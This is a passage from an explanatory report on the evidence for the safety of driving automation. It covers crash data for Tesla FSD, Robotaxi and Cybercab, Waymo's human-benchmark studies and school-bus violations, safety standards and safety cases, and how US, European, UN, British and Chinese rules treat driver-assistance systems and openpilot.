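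Tesla's figures are reasonable evidence that supervised FSD does not cause several times as many airbag crashes as manual driving under the same conditions. If it did, selection and missing reports would be unlikely to turn that into a rate 49% lower. But the figures are poor evidence that FSD itself halves the risk.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance systems in federal data for January to September 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Motorhead says crashes grew faster than miles. Some of the increase comes from where people drive, because the share of FSD miles off highways rose from 36% to 42% in a year. At Tesla's 2025 crash rates for each type of road, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%.

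Tesla's European tests add little to the crash evidence. Its engineering drivers covered 793,000 miles without a collision that the company attributes to FSD, but ordinary Tesla drivers in North America would have only 0.4 major collisions over that distance, on average.

### "25 times better"

In November 2026 Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD and said it handled safety-critical cases 25 times better. Schock (2026), in *Tesla FSD v15 startet*, reports that the claim refers to the rate of critical interventions, meaning takeovers that prevented a likely crash or serious violation. Tesla credits an improved network for processing camera images. Tesla did not give the earlier rate or say how it measured the change.

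The 25-fold improvement is weak evidence of safety without a baseline. If the previous version needed a critical intervention every 1,000 miles, the new one would need one every 25,000, or every 250,000 if the previous figure was 10,000. Only the 250,000-mile figure would come near the distance a human driver covers between serious crashes.

The definition of an intervention can affect the reported rate more than the software does. In 2024 the American firm AMCI Testing drove more than 1,000 miles with version 12.5, and its drivers intervened about once every 13 miles. In early 2025 a volunteer project that collects owners' reports put version 13 at 400 to 500 miles per critical intervention, more than 30 times AMCI's figure. The software had improved in between, but AMCI counted all interventions and the volunteers counted only those they judged critical.

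An intervention rate can also fall because drivers trust the system more and let it continue where they used to take over. A fair test would give drivers written instructions on when to intervene, and simulate what would have happened without each intervention.

Such a test could be small. If the old version needs a critical intervention every 1,000 miles, 100,000 miles on each version should produce about 100 interventions with the old one and four with the new. A hundred cars could drive that far in a few days. Schock looked for independent figures and found none. Schock also noted that Elon Musk made similar promises about versions 12 and 14.

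### Tesla's cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless miles avoid most of the problems of supervised ones, because no human in the driver's seat can catch the system's errors. Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its Robotaxis in Texas on 22 January 2026. Motorhead calculates that by the end of September the cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without monitors and had been in 24 reported crashes. Another 19 crashes happened with a monitor on board.

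Twenty-four crashes in 2 million miles is one every 83,000 miles. Fortune (2026) calculated one crash every 57,000 miles for the earlier, mostly monitored service, based on 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles. It compared this rate with one crash every 500,000 miles for the average American and concluded that Tesla's cars crashed eight times as often.

That comparison is unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies must report minor incidents that an ordinary driver would not report to police. In Dallas, a Robotaxi drove over a pothole at 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). The federal data list this as a crash with a fixed object.

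IIHS examined 736 crashes of automated cars on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a person would probably have reported 22% of them to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, about five would have been reported, compared with four for the average driver. The share could well be higher now, since a 2025 rule change removed some of the smallest incidents from the reports. There are too few crashes to show whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

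In July 2026 Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Federal data already contained three driverless crashes for May and three for June, so the claim depends on what Tesla considers notable. There were then nine crashes in August and six in September, which Motorhead presents as a deterioration. But if the mileage totals for late July and the end of September are both right, the cars drove about 1.6 million miles between those dates, four times as far as in all the months before, so the number of crashes per mile probably fell.

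In five Robotaxi crashes, three of them after January 2026, a remote operator was driving the car instead of the software. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. For a fair count, Tesla would have to say how often remote operators drive and for how many miles.

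The Cybercab, a two-seat Tesla with no steering wheel for passengers, entered the service in Austin in September 2026. It was involved in eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the eight happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, during tests with a driver. Tesla has not published the Cybercab's mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

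Tesla's Robotaxi fleet is still small. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates it at 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs combined. The document concerns a petition, supported by three videos, which alleges that Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has the best evidence of any company, and its record shows what a convincing comparison looks like. But its cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, use detailed maps and learn from more than imitation, so that record doesn't show that a camera-only system is safe.

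By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo estimates how many crashes of each type human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
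| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in each city and leave out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It also publishes the federal report numbers for the crashes it counts, so other researchers can check the counts.

One adjustment favours Waymo. About 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so the company raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower, compared with 82% with the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

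The advantage has also lasted as the service has grown. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the first 7.14 million driverless miles with human driving and found 85% fewer injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. It found 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

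Waymo's staff carried out these studies, so the independent check by IIHS is important. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from the federal reports, keeping only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate, close to Waymo's own estimate.

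IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The San Francisco reduction is well below the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports there. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods. Waymo's weighting by area may also contribute to the gap, because it compares the company's cars with human drivers on busier streets.

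The reduction also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 72. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was only 48%. In many of these, a person probably drove into the back of a Waymo, which better software can only partly prevent.

Even 271 million miles are too few to compare deaths, because at the average US rate human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over that distance. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it covers hardly any of the driving people mostly use openpilot for.

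### A failure that crash rates miss

Waymo's cars have also repeatedly broken US traffic law by failing to wait for school buses with flashing red lights. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped, or were stopping, set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop sign. The recall filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*), so the failure did not affect Waymo's crash statistics.

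The Austin school district recorded 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin in January 2026, two months after Waymo finished its software update. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update worked, covering 2,895 cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

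Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the update, so the update did not end the failures, though it may still have had some effect. The agency had opened its first investigation only a month before the update was complete. Waymo's fleet was also growing, so its cars probably met more school buses afterwards. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, and how many they passed in each period. The agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

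Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026)). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. A record of every encounter with a stopped school bus would be better evidence.

### What is missing for openpilot

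comma publishes the total distance driven in cars with its devices, but not how many of those miles openpilot drove on each type of road, or with which version. It has no published count of airbag crashes, and no crash rate for the same cars when the owner is driving. It also doesn't publish critical interventions, or how often its cabin camera finds the driver distracted on each type of road.

comma could supply much of this, because its devices can record the road, the driver and the car's controls whether or not openpilot is engaged. It would have to separate official openpilot from modified versions, and find a way to learn of crashes that destroy the device or happen where it has no connection.

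| Data set | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of driver attention | Many people watch the road less as they get used to driver assistance | How many crashes this causes, and how well openpilot's present monitoring prevents it |
| Tesla's FSD crash rates | Supervised FSD is unlikely to cause several times as many airbag crashes as manual driving | Whether FSD makes driving safer, and how it would drive alone |
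| Tesla's version 15 claim | Tesla believes the new version needs fewer critical interventions | The old rate, the new rate and how Tesla measured them |
| Robotaxi and Cybercab crash reports | The cars can drive without anyone at the wheel, with occasional remote driving | Whether they crash more or less often than people |
| Waymo's studies and the IIHS check | Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than people on city streets | Deaths, freeways and any system with other sensors |
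| Waymo's school-bus incidents | The software update did not end the violations | How often the cars still pass a stopped bus |
| comma's mileage and usage figures | People use openpilot for about half of their miles | Whether driving with openpilot is safer than driving the same car without it |

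## What must a developer prove before the law lets the system drive?

In the United States, a developer can sell a driver-assistance system without first proving to any official that it drives well, while in Europe an authority must approve the system before customers may use it. Neither kind of law specifies in much detail what counts as good evidence, so engineers have written safety standards to define it. Most of these standards are voluntary, but lawmakers have begun to borrow from them.

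### What the safety standards ask

| Standard | Question | Example on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | What if a part fails? | The processor overheats and the steering commands stop |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | What if nothing fails but the system misjudges? | Low sun hides a stopped lorry |
| UL 4600 (2020) | Is the whole safety argument sound? | The developer never tested at dusk, and no one noticed the gap |
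| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Is the learned component adequately developed? | The training recordings contain hardly any stopped lorries |

ISO 26262 grades each possible malfunction by how badly it could hurt people (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (1 to 4), and how hard it is for the driver to prevent harm (1 to 3). The standard uses a table to turn these grades into a level, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, and 7 means level A.

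Suppose a fault jerks the steering at 70 mph. It scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which puts it at level D. If limits on the steering command keep the movement gentle enough for at least 99% of drivers to correct, the controllability score drops to 1 and the fault falls to level B. The panda's code limits openpilot's steering for this reason. At level D, the target for dangerous hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours, and phone processors aren't designed to meet that target. comma says it observes ISO 26262 guidelines, which is a weaker claim than certification by an independent assessor.

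ISO 21448 covers crashes in which every part worked as designed. Most failures of learned driving models are of this kind. Developers look for conditions that lead the system to misjudge, such as glare, and for foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading messages. They then try to reduce both known and undiscovered dangerous situations. Following the standard doesn't show how many undiscovered ones remain.

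UL 4600, a standard whose drafting Phil Koopman led, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists many things that developers tend to forget and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a pass mark or a required number of test miles. It covers only vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it does not apply to Level 2 systems, though their makers can borrow the method.

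ISO/PAS 8800 covers how developers choose, label and check training data, and how they test a learned component and monitor it after release. It is meant to prevent faults like the one in 2017, when openpilot learned to steer too far to the right because of a drifting gyroscope.

### No requirement leads to a weight

Under ISO 26262, engineers should be able to trace every safety requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. They can do this for the panda, where each steering limit is implemented in a few lines of code and checked by a simple test.

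In a learned policy, the requirement that the car start braking at least 150 metres from a stationary vehicle doesn't correspond to any line of code or any single weight (one of the network's adjustable values). Millions of weights together produce the behaviour, and they also affect how the car follows a bend.

Another common check is whether the tests have run every line of the code. A neural network does nearly the same arithmetic for every image, so processing one picture of an empty road can run almost all of its code. The developer could then have close to full coverage without testing how the system responds to a stopped car. Engineers also can't work out which parts need testing again after retraining a network, though they can after changing a hand-written module.

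Developers can instead require a minimum number of recordings of stopped vehicles at each distance and in each kind of light, and a test in which the car brakes early enough in, say, 99.9% of approaches. openpilot's network also outputs the position of the vehicle ahead, which engineers can check directly. A strictly pure policy outputs only steering and acceleration, so engineers could measure when it braked but not whether it had detected the vehicle.

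All this produces a statistical claim that is only as good as the choice of tests. Tracing requirements makes a fault easier to find and to correct without disturbing anything else. But supporters of learned driving can fairly point out that it never guaranteed safety, since engineers can trace a wrong requirement perfectly.

### A short safety case for a motorway system

A windscreen device might have one forward camera and a policy, learned by imitation, that controls steering and speed while a driver supervises. The developer's top claim might be that, on motorways in clear daylight at up to 70 mph, people who use the system have no more serious crashes per mile than they would have in the same cars without it. Five further claims have to support this one.

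| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system operates only within its operational design domain | Tests in which it refuses to start on other roads; closed-loop and track results for situations within the domain | Roadworks or a storm can begin in the middle of a drive |
| It detects when it has reached its limits | Tests with glare, dirt and rain that count missed warnings and false alarms | A sharp image of something unfamiliar may trigger no warning |
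| A hardware failure leaves the car controllable | Tests that unplug the camera or freeze the processor at speed | No second computer can keep steering |
| The driver takes over in time | Staged surprises for ordinary drivers after a long, uneventful drive | Drivers relax as the system improves |
| Updates do not make it less safe | All tests repeated for every version, then a staged release | A rare fault may take longer to appear than the next update |

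To support even the first claim, the developer has to add a map and a hand-written rule about where the system may start, because training a network to copy drivers doesn't keep it off country lanes.

The hardware claim is harder to support. Suppose the device fails at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) in a bend with a radius $R$ of 1,000 metres, and the steering immediately straightens. After $t$ seconds, the car has moved sideways by about

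$$d = \frac{v^2t^2}{2R} = 0.49\,t^2 \text{ metres}$$

The wheels start 0.9 metres from the line and reach it after 1.4 seconds. A driver with hands on the wheel would feel the change and could correct it, but a driver with folded arms would probably react too late.

For the driver's part, let $m$ be the fraction of stopped vehicles that the system fails to handle, and $q$ the fraction of those failures that the driver also fails to correct. Let $h$ be the fraction of stopped vehicles that the same driver would hit without the system. For this one danger, the top claim is true only if

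$$m\,q \le h$$

Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars measured something close to $q$ in 2018. On a test track, volunteers supervised a very reliable system for half an hour. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the system did not brake. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits.

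If $q$ is 28% and an unassisted driver would hit one stopped vehicle in 1,000 (an invented figure), the system can fail to handle at most about one in 280 to match that rate. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 840 varied approaches without a failure, far more than comma's 25 simulated ones. Victor's test was harder than most encounters with a stopped car, which drivers can usually see from further away. If $q$ were only 5%, about 150 approaches would be enough.

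The driver's takeover is the weakest part of the safety case. Many of Victor's volunteers crashed, and most of the claims in the table, though listed separately, depend on the driver. The driver has to act when the system warns of glare, when the device fails, and when an update introduces a fault. A developer could strengthen the case by adding a radar that brakes independently or by limiting the system to a lower speed. Another million recordings of ordinary driving would help less, unless they greatly reduced $m$.

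### The United States checks afterwards

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors but include no general test of how well a driving system handles traffic. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains that manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and the agency investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to comply. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

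Until such rules exist, NHTSA relies on finding problems after a system has gone on sale. Its Standing General Order on crash reporting, as amended in 2025, gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes. The order only requires reporting, so a company can comply fully while selling a dangerous system. NHTSA must show that the system has a defect before it can order a recall.

Tesla self-certified its Cybercab, telling NHTSA that the cars met all applicable standards, and put the first ones into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 cars the same day. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA asks how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to them.

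On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. One, described in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), was about the rule that brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". The agency also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the Cybercab, which could conflict with the ban on disabling required safety equipment. Tesla answered by the extended deadline of 30 October, but the public version of its reply is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential.

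A brake pedal is arguably useless in a car that no one inside is supposed to drive. NHTSA seems to agree, because it has proposed dropping the requirement for cars with higher levels of automation (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). But the existing standards remain in force until the agency finishes changing them. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox applied for and received a temporary exemption. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, said the Cybercab audit probably indicates that the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla" (Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

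The audit covers equipment and certification, so even if Tesla wins on every point, the result will not show that the Cybercab can recognise a stopped lorry.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require makers of Level 3, 4 and 5 systems to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The January draft would let manufacturers certify their own safety cases. It would also bar states from regulating vehicles whose safety case is on file with NHTSA, though Smart Cities Dive notes a possible exception for rules on vehicles already in use.

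The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supports the proposal because a single federal policy would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, has "grave concerns" about how much authority the proposal would move to the federal government. This concern is reasonable because if a safety case is wrong and only the developer has checked it, a state that noticed the problem might be unable to act. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment to catch such errors.

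A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 along party lines on 10 February (Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*). The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026), of 21 May, does not list it, but does list a broader vehicle safety bill, approved 48 to 1. In any case, a law that starts at Level 3 would not apply to openpilot or supervised FSD.

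### Europe approves first

European authorities approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. For driver assistance, the main rules are in UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024. The system must check that the driver is paying attention and escalate its warnings if the driver isn't. The manufacturer must have a safety management process, which the authority audits, and must report on how the system performs after sale.

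Regulation 171 did not allow everything Tesla wanted FSD to do. For the rest, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, used Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which lets a member state make an exception for technology that has no common rules yet (heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*). The manufacturer must show that the technology is at least as safe as the rules would require.

RDW approved FSD (Supervised) for the Netherlands in April 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that the test programme included 1.6 million km on EU roads, more than 4,500 track scenarios and documents on over 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that the authority spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests, with over 1,000 runs, and had its data experts review Tesla's statistics.

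This is much more than US law requires before sale. RDW also sensibly compared FSD Supervised with recent Teslas that lacked it, which avoids comparing a new car with an old one. But the FSD data came from test vehicles. If trained test drivers were supervising them, as in the European tests that Tesla has described, the results may not apply to customers who have used the system for a year.

When RDW granted the approval, it called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In its later explanation, RDW said only that the system is at least as safe as the others. Neither statement establishes whether using the system is safer than driving without assistance.

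RDW now requires monthly reports instead of annual ones. In its explanation, published after a parliamentary debate in June, it said nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km "without any relevant incidents". That is only about 600 km per car. At the US rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.16 deaths over the whole distance, so a record without deaths is almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. Its value as evidence about less serious crashes depends on which incidents RDW considers relevant.

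The approval process has also led to a hand-written limit on learned driving. In November, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a 50 km/h street, this lowers the maximum from 75 to 55 km/h. A regulator can easily check a numerical cap like this, but would struggle to verify that a network had stopped imitating drivers who speed.

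Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. RDW has asked the EU to extend the approval to all member states, and nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch with national approvals, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). Germany's transport minister wants fast approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi) reports that the European Commission wants further safety changes first. The member states may vote on 15 December. Approval needs a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

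The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, objects that an unelected committee could allow hands-off driving in cities after meeting in private (ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026)). It has also asked RDW how it checked that the system would be equally safe in other member states, where roads and traffic differ. This is a good question because some learned models perform much worse in a new city.

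Outsiders can't easily tell what a developer must prove before the law lets the system drive. According to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026), Tesla asked for its European safety file to stay sealed, and RDW says it cannot always disclose commercially sensitive information. European approval is therefore an independent check that other researchers can't repeat.

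### When nobody has to watch the road

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation on automated driving systems (Level 3 and above). It requires audited safety management, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Manufacturers must also show that their virtual tests are credible (UN News, 2026), record data, and monitor the cars in use. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests.

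This suits learned policies, which might be trained to pass any fixed test. It also gives more discretion to whoever judges the safety case, because "no unreasonable risk" sets no numerical threshold.

Two texts of the regulation were due for a vote in June. One was a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can put into their own law while keeping self-certification. The other was a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles in advance and recognise each other's approvals. Reports of the June vote describe the global text. ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership, wrote that it would enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may differ because there are two texts. The global text does not by itself authorise any car to drive, because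 each country must still adopt it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, and it can also apply to a single event. Waymo's low crash rate would be good evidence that its cars are safe overall, but a car that set off past a school bus with flashing lights would still fall short of how a careful driver behaves. The Act specifies no crash rate, so the government has to turn the phrase into tests. The Act also makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives, and protects the person inside from prosecution for its driving. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

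China helped to draft the global regulation and is preparing a mandatory national standard for automated driving. Wang's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reports that the draft standard was complete and awaiting approval by June 2026. It includes standardised test scenarios and requirements to inform and train users so that they don't rely on the system too much. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says that its detailed requirements will cover Levels 3 and 4. The industry ministry published a separate draft for Level 2 systems in September 2025 and intended it to apply from 2027. That draft would affect more people, because over 60% of new cars in China already have advanced driver assistance.

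### Devices that owners fit themselves

All these laws assume that a manufacturer builds a car, decides what software controls it and is responsible for the result. With openpilot, one company makes the car, another sells the device, and the owner installs software that a volunteer may have modified.

| Place | Factory-fitted driver assistance | openpilot in an owner's car |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker certifies the car, and NHTSA investigates later | Needs no federal approval, but NHTSA can investigate the device and software |
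| European Union | An authority approves it before sale | The car's original approval doesn't cover it, and national rules on modified cars apply |
| Britain | An authority approves it before sale | The user is still the driver, and no company takes over responsibility for the driving |
| China | The ministry approves car models and their systems | Traffic law forbids unauthorised changes to a car's registered construction or features |

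US federal law forbids manufacturers, dealers and repair shops from disabling equipment that the safety standards require, but the ban does not cover owners, including those who unplug the factory camera and connect a comma four. comma also sells the device without software capable of controlling a car. The company is still within NHTSA's reach, as the agency's 2016 letter and current investigation show, but this arrangement complicates a recall. A recall needs a manufacturer that can notify owners and provide a remedy, and someone who publishes a free modified version of the software may have no list of users and no money.

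European law can be stricter on the owner. In Germany, a car loses its operating permit if someone changes it in a way likely to endanger others. An owner could be driving illegally even if openpilot steers better than the factory system it replaced. To legalise such devices, an authority would have to approve the combination of device, software and car for every model openpilot supports.

The main argument for stricter treatment is that a car doing 70 mph is equally dangerous to others no matter who sold the software, and the people in nearby cars never agreed to take part in an experiment. A carmaker tests its driver assistance with the brakes and steering of a particular model, while comma has to make one policy work with hundreds of models, including some whose steering responds too slowly. After a crash, each party can also blame another's part of the system.

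comma's defenders can reply that American carmakers don't need approval for their Level 2 systems either, so singling out a small company would be arbitrary. Most factory systems did badly in the IIHS ratings of safeguards, whereas openpilot's driver monitoring had impressed Consumer Reports. Anybody can read openpilot's code, unlike Tesla's sealed file. And if approval cost millions for each car model, comma might close while volunteers went on sharing the software without a company to test it.

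The argument about openness is strong for the panda's limits, which an outsider can read and test, but weaker for the driving policy. Publishing the weights lets other people run the network, but they can't tell from reading the weights whether it will miss a parked lorry at sunset.

A fair rule would depend on what a system does and how many people use it, and would treat Tesla and comma alike. It could require anyone who sells the public a system that steers and brakes to keep a safety case for each supported group of cars, preserve crash recordings, and report serious crashes. Someone who modifies a single car could remain under the ordinary law on dangerous vehicles. The rule would work only if the law treated a device and the driving software it is advertised with as one product, even if the customer has to download the software separately.
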